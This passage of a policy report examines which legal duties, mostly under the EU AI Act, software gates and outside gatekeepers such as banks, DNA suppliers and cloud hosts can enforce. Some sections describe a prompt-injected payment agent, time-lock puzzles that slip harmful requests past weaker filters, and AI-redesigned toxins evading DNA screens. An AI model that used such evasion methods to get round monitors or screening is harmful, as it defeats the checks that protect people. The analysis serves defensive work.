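Scores from 2026 suggest the pattern has continued. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index in February 2026. It is the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, which is only slightly larger than the models in the gaming-GPU comparison. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025, when it was the leading model according to Epoch AI. The small model was therefore about 11 months behind, although the margins of error on both scores are several points wide.

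A model small enough to run on a gaming GPU may soon match Kimi K3. Kimi K3's preliminary score, calculated by scaling01, was 155.5, close to the 155.9 of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from February 2026. If small models keep matching the frontier within a year, one will reach Kimi K3's score by about February 2027, when Kimi K3's weights will have been public for only about seven months.

### Delay and cost

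The developer's decision to publish is the last strong control on an open-weight model. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. During that time, the company could still have changed the model or cancelled the release. Casper and colleagues recommend research into longer periods of limited access, during which a developer watches for unexpected uses before publishing the weights.

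Restricting access to a closed model with a dangerous skill also delays most attackers until an open model catches up. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. A delay of four to seven months is much more valuable if companies use it to repair their software.

Restrictions built into a model can still make misuse harder after its weights are public. Filtering the training data seems the better choice for a field such as biology, because it also works against people who never modify the model, and they are probably the large majority. The case for training a model to resist modification is weaker until a defence survives long attacks without making the model much worse. Neither method makes misuse much harder for someone who can download a version that another person has already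 modified.

An operator who switches from a gated model to an ungated one may also pay less, at least for work that both can do. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run of AISI's network test cost about $85 with either of two gated Claude models, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both ungated.

There is no delay for much regulated work, because it does not need a frontier model. For example, a model from last year can rank job applicants, and it will run on a recruiter's desktop computer.

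## Which legal duties can a machine check at the moment of action?

Even if every problem with hardware, custody and open weights were solved, and a recruiter's AI system could reject an applicant only through the gate, the gate would still enforce only the rules it can check at that moment. It can check whether a person has approved the rejection. But the AI Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and no database entry shows whether they can.

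### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program step by step and halting it before a forbidden step. Reference monitors, firewalls and the payment gate all work this way. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done, but no information about what it will do later or what it would have done with different inputs.

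A policy therefore has to meet three conditions:

- It judges each run of the program separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a policy that meets these conditions a *safety property*, which roughly means that some specified bad thing never happens. More formally, let P be the set of acceptable runs and σ any run. P is a safety property if

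σ is not in P ⇒ for some i, no continuation of the first i steps of σ is in P

Schneider proved that no monitor of this type can enforce a policy that isn't a safety property.

One of the paper's examples of an enforceable policy forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. The rule "No payment above €10,000 without prior approval" works the same way, because an unapproved payment would break it at a definite moment.

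A rule that every supplier eventually gets paid is not enforceable. If the company hasn't paid after 300 days, it could still pay on day 301, so at no point has it definitely broken the rule. Schneider makes this point about access to a shared resource, and notes that a maximum waiting time turns the policy into a safety property, as a 30-day limit would for supplier payments. But a monitor that can only halt the agent still can't enforce the limit, because halting the agent on day 30 does not pay anyone. Schneider accepts that such monitors can't enforce some safety properties. Many legal duties have the same problem because they require someone to report something, inform someone or repair something, and blocking an action does not fulfill the duty.

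Discrimination is hard to check for a different reason. Whether a hiring model rejected a woman because of her sex depends on what it would have done with the same application from a man. Schneider's first condition excludes policies like this one, which depend on other possible runs. An auditor can test the model with both applications, but a gate that has only the real one cannot determine whether her sex caused the rejection.

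A monitor can avoid some of these limits by enforcing a rule stricter than the law, but it then blocks some lawful acts too. At the extreme, a gate could comply with every prohibition by blocking all actions.

### Three kinds of duty

A definite moment of violation is not enough for a gate, which must also be able to find out whether the condition holds. "No unqualified person may approve a rejection" is a safety property, but software can't tell from a login whether its owner is any good at judging job applications. Legal duties therefore fall into three kinds, according to what decides whether someone has met them:

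- **Machine state.** Software can read the answer from records or systems within its reach. An approval exists, for example, or a log is less than six months old.
- **Evidence.** The answer depends on what someone did or measured elsewhere, such as whether an engineer tested the model properly. The gate can check a signed statement about the test, but not the test itself.
- **Judgement.** Someone has to weigh the facts, and competent people could disagree. Whether a remaining risk is acceptable is an example.

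Software can easily make an evidence duty look like a machine-state duty. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025) describes a "policy engine" that checks evidence such as signatures or proof of payment, then issues a permission that a separate guardian applies. A hospital could use it to require the data owners' signatures before anyone downloads patient scans. The engine can verify the signatures with near certainty, but it has to rely on the owners' assurance that they had the patients' consent to sign, because that is a fact about the hospital.

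### Sorting the AI Act

Article 26 of the AI Act lists the duties of organisations that deploy high-risk AI systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring. Our company's payment agent is probably not high-risk, so its €10,000 rule is company policy rather than a duty under this article. The table follows the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, but the sorting is this report's own. Each paragraph of the article is listed under the kind of question most likely to decide an ordinary case.

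| Paragraph | What the deployer must do | Decided by | What a gate could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take appropriate measures to follow the provider's instructions | Judgement | Numerical limits in the instructions |
| 2 | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need | Evidence | The approver is on a list |
| 3 | Nothing new (it preserves other legal duties) | – | – |
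| 4 | Ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative | Evidence | The data come from an approved source |
| 5 | Monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents | Judgement | Nobody uses a suspended system |
| 6 | Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Machine state | Nobody deletes a log early |
| 7 | Tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work | Evidence | A record of the notice exists |
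| 8 | If a public body, register and avoid unregistered systems | Machine state | The system is in the EU database |
| 9 | Use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment | Evidence | An assessment is on file |
| 10 | If identifying suspects from recorded biometric data, request authorisation within 48 hours and do only what is strictly necessary | Judgement | A request exists by hour 48, and use stops after a refusal |
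| 11 | Tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them | Machine state | The notice went out before the decision |
| 12 | Cooperate with the authorities | Judgement | Nothing useful |

Some of these duties were hard to classify. Paragraph 6 requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" as well as the six-month minimum, so someone has to decide whether six months is enough. Paragraph 4 could count as judgement because of the word "sufficiently". A gate could handle the authorisation in paragraph 10 well, but a court's approval doesn't make every later search strictly necessary.

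The other seven articles contain most of the duties discussed in proposals for gates. Das goes through each article and suggests which parts software could enforce.

| Article | Subject | Decided by | What a gate could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Prohibited practices | Judgement | The act is not in a category that lawyers have ruled out |
| 9 | Risk management | Judgement | The act respects limits set by the risk assessment |
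| 10 | Training and test data | Evidence | The model is the version someone approved |
| 12 | Automatic logging | Machine state | The system has recorded the event |
| 14 | Human oversight | Judgement | The required approvals exist |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Evidence | The model has a test certificate and its sensor data are recent |
| 50 | Disclosure and marking of AI content | Machine state | The notice or mark is present |

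Article 9 clearly requires judgement, since the remaining risk must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable", in the wording given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9*. Das accepts that a gate can't make that judgement, but it can apply rules that follow from it, such as refusing to let a model act alone when its confidence is below a set level. Under Article 10, a gate can refuse a credit recommendation from any model other than "approved-model-17". This enforces somebody's approval of the training data but doesn't show that the data were good.

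One of Article 5's new bans covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The same image file can therefore be lawful or unlawful, depending on consent. A record of consent would help, but the gate would need evidence that the right person gave it freely. A provider could instead block all nude images of real people, which is Schneider's stricter rule in practice. This would prevent the violation but block lawful images that people have agreed to. The ban on offering such systems also depends partly on whether the provider's safeguards are "reasonable and adequate", which a regulator or a court must decide.

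The two tables contain 18 provisions that impose duties. Whether the duty is met depends on machine state for 5 of them, on evidence for 6 and on judgement for 7. Another reader might classify two or three differently, but machine state seems unlikely to be enough for a majority.

However, a gate could check something useful under 17 of the 18. Both figures are fair, so a buyer should ask which one a supplier is using. A product that "covers" Article 14 may check only that an approval exists and leave the rest to the customer. The 5 out of 18 is also not the share of harm a gate could prevent, because a six-month log requirement counts as much as all of risk management.

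Companies seem least prepared for the evidence duties. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, a consultant who helps companies prepare for Article 26 says the test will be whether they can show how they use, monitor and log each system. A gate can produce some of that evidence as a by-product, because it records which actions took effect and under which approval.

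### Which duties apply now

Only two of the eight articles, 5 and 50, apply in December 2026. The others would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed them. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives these dates:

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Article 5, original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 5, new bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
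| Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2), marking by generators already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 9, 10, 12, 14, 15 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in regulated products listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation, the delay is due to late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. These are also problems for anyone building a gate, since an engineer can't encode a requirement whose details are unsettled. Of the 18 provisions, 16 are still pending.

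Hiring systems on the market before 2 December 2027 get further relief, because the high-risk rules apply to them only after a significant change to their design. The vendor can keep selling new copies of the same model under this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A vendor might hesitate to build a gate into an old product in case that counted as a significant change.

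### A signature is not attention

Das's gate would tie each of the recruiter's approvals to one exact rejection, as it does with payments. But if the recruiter clicked "approve" 300 times in ten minutes, or once every two seconds, all 300 approvals would be valid and every rejection would take effect.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. An inspector can test a stop button, but there is no similar test for whether a recruiter was aware of automation bias when making a decision.

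Automation bias affects experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20%. A recruiter with a long queue may well do worse than radiologists making careful judgements in an experiment, but hiring is a different task and the exact figures won't carry over.

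In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter of the economic research institute ZEW says too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea". Walter adds that people often can't tell how a model reached its result, which makes the result hard to evaluate.

A second approval is a limited safeguard, even when it comes from a different person. Article 14's two-person rule for certain biometric matches has exceptions for some police and border work. Where the rule applies, both people may see the AI's answer before they look at the face, and so may make the same mistake. The second person may also just trust the first.

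Better design can make approval stronger evidence that a recruiter reviewed the application. The gate could require a minimum reading time, or have the recruiter record a view before seeing the AI's recommendation. An employer could also insert fake cases with obvious errors, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto baggage scans. A recruiter who normally catches half of the bad rejections would approve ten in a row only about once in a thousand times (0.5^10). Such a run gives the employer evidence about the recruiter's habits, but the gate still can't check whether the recruiter read the particular application being rejected. A company that introduced approvals only to satisfy a regulator may also not want to find out.

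Under Article 50, publishers must label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that review means deliberately examining the substance, and that superficial or formal checks don't count. Software that releases unlabelled articles once an editor clicks "reviewed" would therefore let through articles that had only the superficial checks the Commission rejects.

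### Marking AI-generated content

Marking is a better task for a machine. Article 50(2) requires providers to ensure that AI-generated audio, images, video and text carry a machine-readable mark and can be detected as artificial. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can add the mark to each image and refuse to release any image without one. This requires no human attention, and the software doesn't have to determine whether the image is artificial, because it generated the image itself.

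Some borderline cases still require judgement. The Commission's guidelines exempt source code and very short strings of characters, which software can usually recognise. They also exempt AI that only assists with standard editing, but it is less obvious whether an edit corrects a photograph or changes it.

Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes with something people can see or hear without special tools, so they can't rely on the provider's hidden mark. Whether something is a deepfake depends partly on whether its audience would take it for real. A gate can check for the label once someone has made that judgment.

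According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, AI agents likely to deal with people must also disclose that they are artificial and whom they act for, and repeat this at key steps such as authorisation. If our company's payment agent emails a supplier about an invoice, software could easily check that the email contains the disclosure.

All this works while the provider controls the generator. An operator with open weights can skip the marking step, or try to remove a built-in mark by training the model further.

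The AI Act exempts many AI systems released under open-source licences, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the exemption does not cover systems that fall under Article 5 or Article 50. A developer who releases an open-source generator covered by Article 50 must therefore build in the marking. A person who uses the generator to make a deepfake for purely personal purposes is outside the Act, although other laws may apply. A business that makes a deepfake with it must label the deepfake, but the regulator can enforce this duty only after finding the business.

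A mark is therefore good evidence that content is artificial, but a missing mark is little evidence either way. Marking will help with the large amount of AI content from people who have no reason to hide it. It will help least against someone who wants to pass off a fake as real, who may need only one unmarked image.

Companies can sign a Code of Practice on marking and labelling instead of working out the details themselves. The Commission has assessed the Code as adequate and says signatories can rely on it, while companies that don't sign may face more requests for information. Orrick notes that the Code is voluntary and that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Fines under Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so large providers have a strong reason to mark their output, though anonymous operators have almost no reason to do so.

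### When the gate has to understand the request

The payment gate compares numbers and signatures, but some proposed gates would have to classify requests as harmful or harmless, usually with a smaller and cheaper model than the one they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this arrangement has a limit.

The paper proves that, for some models, no efficient prompt filter can work. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to write but take at least a certain amount of computing time to read. A filter with less time than that cannot distinguish a harmful request in this form from a harmless one, while a more powerful model behind the filter has enough time to read the request and answer it. A further result shows that filtering the answers is also infeasible in one natural setting.

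The theorem requires secure time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers believe exist but have not proved to exist. It also requires a filter with less computing power than the model, and a model that will decode the request and answer it. Ball and colleagues show that such models can exist, but they do not show that every commercial model is one.

Despite the theorem, a filter may still catch nearly all the harmful requests that people send, because most people don't hide them with cryptography. The theorem doesn't rule out a filter with as much computing power as the model, though running one could roughly double the computation for each answer. It also doesn't cover monitors that read the model's internal activity, like the one OpenAI introduced in August 2026. Ball and colleagues argue from their results that safety has to come partly from inside the model, not only from filters around it.

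The result barely affects the payment gate. However cleverly someone hides an instruction in an invoice, the resulting payment must show its amount and recipient, because the bank could not process it otherwise. The gate checks those details without having to interpret the invoice. This is a good reason to put gates on actions rather than on text when an action causes the harm. Gating actions doesn't help when the text itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon.

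### How much the proposals claim

Das's draft explicitly leaves people to decide whether a system is high-risk, whether a practice is prohibited, whether human oversight is legally sufficient and whether an organisation complies with the Act. Its design starts after they have turned those answers into constraints that software can check. Das limits the design to selected acts with serious consequences and considers it disproportionate for ordinary uses of AI.

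A gate that reliably stops unapproved payments, exports of data to unknown recipients and unmarked images is worth having, even if it can't enforce the whole Act and people must still decide every question of judgement. Hospitals lock medicine cabinets even though a lock can't check whether the doctor chose the right drug. But this doesn't support the bolder claim on Futurium that execution-time governance removes every need to trust the operator, since most of the provisions above depend on evidence or judgement that often comes from the operator.

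The partial approach is also weak for some decisions in the fields where Das most wants gates. These are defence, critical infrastructure and satellites, where a wrong act could be irreversible. (The AI Act exempts purely military systems.) Some decisions in those fields suit a gate well, such as refusing to open a valve when the pressure reading is too high. But judging whether a military target is lawful is far harder than judging whether an invoice is genuine. For decisions like that, the gate would mostly check that a person had approved, and a tired officer, like a recruiter, can approve without careful review.

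Someone also has to write the constraints. In Das's draft they come from "an authorised external governance process", which for many companies would in practice mean their own compliance department. If the department decides that only rejections of applicants with more than ten years' experience need human review, the gate will enforce that rule whether or not it satisfies the law.

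## Can the check be held by someone the operator depends on?

A company's compliance department can loosen the rules in its own gate but not those at the company's bank. If the bank refuses every payment that lacks a valid approval, it makes no difference whether the request comes from the approved agent, a downloaded model or a clerk. The bank doesn't have to inspect the model, so broken TEEs and public weights matter much less.

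The check works only if the outside party controls the effect, so that nothing happens until that party acts. It must also be able to recognise a forbidden request from the information it receives. Finally, the operator must have no good substitute for it, because a company that can take a refused request to the outside party's competitor still has what Das calls an uncontrolled parallel path.

### Payments by agents

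Banks control ordinary transfers almost completely, and since 2019 EU rules have required that the customer's authentication code for most online payments be valid only for one amount and one payee. If malware changes either, the code stops working. This works much like the digest in Das's design, except that the bank does the checking. Companies that use dedicated corporate payment systems can be exempt if regulators consider those systems equally secure.

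The rules are written for payments that a person is there to approve, but an agent may buy something while its user is asleep. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025 with backing from Mastercard, PayPal and others, handles this with signed records called mandates. A user who is present signs for the exact goods and price. A user who will be away signs an instruction in advance that sets limits for the agent, such as a maximum price. The protocol is a voluntary industry standard, so it restrains an agent only where the seller or the payment company refuses to proceed without a mandate.

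The bank can hold our company only to rules that the company can't change. The €10,000 threshold is the company's own policy, so the company can ask the bank to raise it. A rule like the legal ban on paying people under sanctions is outside the company's control, and it would still apply if the company switched banks, at least within the same country.

The bank's weakness is that it knows little about the transaction behind a payment. It sees an amount, an account number and perhaps an invoice reference, but not whether the goods arrived. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account, though the customer can go ahead despite a mismatch.

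### Evidence from people who know

The missing facts could come from whoever knows them. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) builds a general design on this idea, borrowing from older institutions. For example, a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid licence, each confirmed by a separate source, but nobody monitors the doctor's reasoning beforehand.

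In this design the agent is a courier that collects evidence but has no power to act. A €24,000 supplier payment would work like this:

1. The agent declares the payment it wants to make. A piece of software called the hub issues a random identifier and lists the evidence required.
2. The agent collects signed statements. The warehouse confirms that the goods arrived, the supplier's bank confirms who owns the account, and a manager approves. Each statement contains the identifier and an expiry time.
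3. The hub checks every signature, identifier and expiry time, makes sure that nothing is missing, and applies a fixed rule. It refuses unless the rule clearly allows the payment.
4. If the rule allows it, the hub makes the payment or gives the agent a permission for that payment only. It records the evidence so that an outsider can check the decision again later.

Suppose text in a forged invoice has taken control of the agent. The agent still cannot sign on the warehouse's behalf, and it cannot reuse last month's delivery note because the identifier would be wrong. It may lie about its reasons, but the hub never relies on the agent's claims about the world. The check therefore works without trusting the agent or knowing which model it uses.

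The design does require trust in the sources. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a source may sign a false statement, and that a stolen key undermines every fact its owner vouches for. A licence can also be revoked between the check and the act, so expiry times have to be short. The design also doesn't stop an agent that pursues a harmful goal through individually legitimate steps.

If the check is meant to restrain the company, the sources must also be independent of the company. In the paper's example of software deployment, the agent needs evidence that the tests passed, that at least two people approved the code and that a scan found no serious vulnerabilities. A software company normally runs those checks itself, so they would restrain its agent but not its management. The prescribing example is stronger because the licence comes from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which a hospital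 can't instruct. In our payment example, the supplier's bank is independent of the company, but the manager and probably the warehouse are not.

Salfeld-Nebgen offers a prototype and worked examples but no tests against attackers. Collecting several statements for each act also takes time and engineering, so Salfeld-Nebgen recommends the design for high-stakes actions, not routine ones.

### Screening DNA orders

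An AI model on a private computer can design a toxic protein, but the design does no physical harm until someone makes the DNA that encodes it. Most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies. IFP points out that an order reveals both the sequence and the customer's identity, so the seller can check the sequence against known dangers and check the buyer.

Many screening tools look for similarity to known dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft noticed that AI might defeat these tools by redesigning a protein so that its sequence looked unfamiliar while its shape, and perhaps its function, stayed the same. They and their colleagues tested the idea in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025).

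AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes a team that used three open-source protein models to generate 76,080 sequences based on 72 proteins, mostly toxins. Without physically making any of the proteins, the team used another AI tool to predict which variants would fold into the right shape, then sent the sequences to four developers of screening software.

*‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DNA screening tools missed thousands of AI-crafted toxin variants. One tool flagged only about 23% of the variants, and in some tests every variant of the poison ricin got through. Other tools did better, and the researchers kept the problem confidential while developers repaired their software.

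Ticong gives an average detection rate of 72% after the repair. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, give 97%, but only for variants that computer predictions rated more likely to work like the natural protein. The 72% appears to include many variants that would probably have been useless, so the 97% is the better guide to the danger, as long as the predictions are right.

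In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, the same team (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the repaired tools could recognise dangerous sequences ordered in pieces. They cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 fragments of 25 to 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA). Two of the four tools worked well on fragments as short as about 50 nucleotides without further changes. A third missed many dangerous fragments and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but alternative versions of both did better.

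At 50 nucleotides, the tools scored from about 0.5 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 means every label was right and 0 is no better than guessing. If half the sequences in a test were dangerous, a tool that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones would score 0.8, while one that caught 75% and wrongly flagged 25% would score 0.5. The gap between the best and worst tools is large enough to matter to a seller choosing one.

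The test also somewhat favoured the screening tools, because it used only designs that at least three of the four had already flagged in full. But a separate laboratory study with harmless proteins suggests that today's design tools may not be good enough to make a working protein that evades a repaired screen. Wittmann and colleagues expect this to change. Screening by similarity will fail if future AI can design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. No tool that predicts function instead is ready for use.

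A good sequence check is not much help if the seller accepts any customer. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. The companies controlled whether the organisation got the fragments, but 36 of them shipped fragments sufficient to reconstruct the virus's genome, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to an industry group committed to screening.

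### Who has to screen

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening synthetic DNA and RNA orders a condition of federal research money. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that laboratories with federal life sciences funding will be allowed to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

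According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, screening has until now relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. NIST will now test the screening software and try to defeat it. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. New machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This puts enforcement back inside a machine that its user owns, with the same custody problems as an AI chip. Machines already in laboratories are a more immediate gap. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is worried about them because the policy encourages but doesn't require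 manufacturers to buy them back. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who welcomes the policy, warns that a buyer could still divide an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole.

Private laboratories, companies and individuals fall outside the policy. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Commerce Department write binding regulations, and the House has a related bill, but neither bill has become law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter in favour of legislation, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The AI companies are asking for a check that others would have to run, so they give up less by supporting it than the manufacturers do.

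Elsewhere, screening is mostly voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that ministers held their first policy debate on the regulation in June 2026. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) expect adoption in 2027. Britain has guidance without penalties, and New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

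A determined buyer has many other suppliers to choose from. Zakaria and colleagues cite more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide, only 69 of which have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others probably screen without advertising it. But skipping the checks can make a supplier cheaper and faster, so companies that pay for screening lose customers to those that don't.

A US law for the whole market would reduce this problem well beyond the United States. American buyers account for roughly 30% to 40% of purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins argue that foreign suppliers would screen to keep them, which could put about half of the world's orders under the rule. China has no national screening policy, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI already belong to the industry group and attest that they screen. That is encouraging, although the exercise with the influenza fragments suggests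 that membership alone proves little.

### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company can stop a customer's work by switching off the rented machines. It knows who pays, which GPUs the customer rents and for how long, and how much data goes in and out, so it can calculate the most computing the customer could have done. A thousand GPUs at 10^15 operations a second perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 30 days. A customer who rents nothing else from that company could not have completed a 10^26-operation training run in that time.

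The calculation covers one cloud company at a time, so a customer who rents from four could stay under a limit at each unless the companies compare records. It also doesn't show what a rented server is used for, because generating fraudulent emails uses GPUs in much the same way as answering customers' questions.

To learn more, the cloud company would have to look inside the customer's virtual machine. It can do this with an ordinary virtual machine, though contracts and privacy law restrict it. It can't with a confidential virtual machine, because the TEE is designed to keep it out. The more private the customer's work is, the less the company can screen its content. The company could accept only confidential virtual machines whose attestation shows an approved monitor, but the check would then depend on attestation again, with the company guarding the hardware.

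Governments have concentrated on checking the customer's identity, which is easier. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finished the rule a year later, when the new administration rescinded the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The December 2026 defence bill would instead use remote-access licences. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent check on the customers of a company that only rents out servers, because such a company is neither a provider nor a deployer under the Act.

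Identity checks can keep out a customer on a sanctions list, and they give investigators a name. They are less effective against a shell company or a reseller that passes the machines on. They also don't apply to an operator who runs an open model on its own hardware.

### Effects that nobody else holds

Many harmful uses of AI need no bank, laboratory supplier or host. When a recruiter rejects an applicant or an insurer sets a premium, the decision takes effect inside the company. An outside body could demand evidence before recognising some internal decisions, as a land registry does before it records a sale, but no such body records job rejections.

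Text and images can do harm as soon as someone reads or sees them. A large social network could refuse unlabelled AI images, but the sender can easily switch to email, a messaging app or a smaller network. Persuasion is even harder to check, because a message that manipulates a voter may be indistinguishable from one that is merely well argued.

Malicious code first runs on its author's own machine, without anyone's authorisation. It causes damage on somebody else's computer, whose owner can require credentials and block unknown programs. These are ordinary cybersecurity measures, worth taking whether or not AI wrote the code. But the attacker can look for the least protected computer among millions, so no single party can prevent the attack by refusing access.

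Even in biology, outside checks on DNA sales cover only part of the risk. Gronvall notes that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and argues for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness as well. Checks on sales also do not block a model's advice on how to use material a laboratory already has.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

An outsider who runs the check learns about the operator's business. Under the new US policy, a DNA supplier must keep its screening records for at least eight years, and screening companies will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A biotech company's orders can reveal what it plans to patent. A cloud company that examined its customers' work would see trade secrets and personal data from thousands of businesses, some of which compete with it.

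Gatekeepers for DNA orders and payments already have much of this information. A seller cannot make DNA without knowing the sequence, and a bank cannot move money without knowing the amount, so the check adds storage and reporting but little new access. In cloud computing, the check would give the host more new access, since a host can run a program without reading its memory.

Careful design can also limit what anyone learns. In Salfeld-Nebgen's prescribing example, the drug-interaction service reports to the hub whether the check was clear and whether the drug is a controlled substance, so the hub does not need the patient's full list of medicines. But the log of decisions is still sensitive, because someone who can read every entry knows who prescribed what and when, even without the medical details.

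The other worry is power, because a bank that can stop illegal payments can also stop lawful ones, and the customer may never find out why. Penalties make gatekeepers more cautious. Under the US policy, one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, so a university may well refuse purchases that the law allows. A government could also later use the same system against political opponents or an unpopular line of research.

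Appeals, published reasons and independent courts would help with wrongful refusals. Competition would also help, because customers could leave an unfair gatekeeper, but it would undermine the gate if they could avoid a fair one just as easily. To prevent this while keeping competition, every gatekeeper has to apply the same narrow legal rule and compete on everything else, much as banks do with sanctions. The most worrying abuse would then be a bad rule, because it would apply everywhere at once.

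Heavy requirements could also reduce the number of gatekeepers, because small firms, unlike large ones, often can't afford compliance staff. Mehta and Hopkins warn of this among DNA suppliers and suggest that small suppliers buy screening from specialist companies instead of building their own. That would keep more suppliers in business, but nearly all the specialist companies are American. A European or Chinese laboratory might reasonably ask who else can read its orders, and whether the US government could have it cut off.

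## How much real-world compliance could be enforced this way?

Gates could enforce a good deal of AI law in some fields and very little in others, depending on whether an outsider has to act first. A bank can refuse a payment and a DNA supplier can refuse an order, but a recruiter can reject an applicant without anyone else's help. Any single estimate of the overall share that gates could enforce will be rough, but working one out shows which assumptions matter most.

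### An estimate from three shares

Suppose someone picks at random one occasion on which a legal duty applies to a use of AI, such as an image that needs a mark or a rejection that needs a person's approval. A gate could enforce the duty on that occasion only if:

- the duty is *decidable*, meaning software can tell at that moment whether someone has met it;
- there is *outside control*, meaning someone other than the party under the duty holds the model's weights, the machine or the effect;
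- the *boundary holds* against the adversary most likely to attack it there.

The enforceable share is then the product of the three:

decidable duties × outside control × boundaries that hold = 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.25

These values are illustrative rather than measured. Machine state determines compliance with only 5 of the 18 AI Act provisions sorted earlier, or 28%. The share should be higher if we count each occasion on which a provision applies, since an image generator may mark millions of images under one risk-management plan. A value of 0.4 therefore seems reasonable. The 0.9 is high because the outside-control figure already excludes most companies that own the whole system. The remaining adversaries are mostly careless employees and ordinary criminals, and a well-guarded gate works against both. The 0.7 depends on who runs AI models, and market data can partly answer that.

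Other values are just as defensible:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decidable duties | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Outside control | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Boundaries that hold | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| **Enforceable share** | **8%** | **25%** | **51%** |

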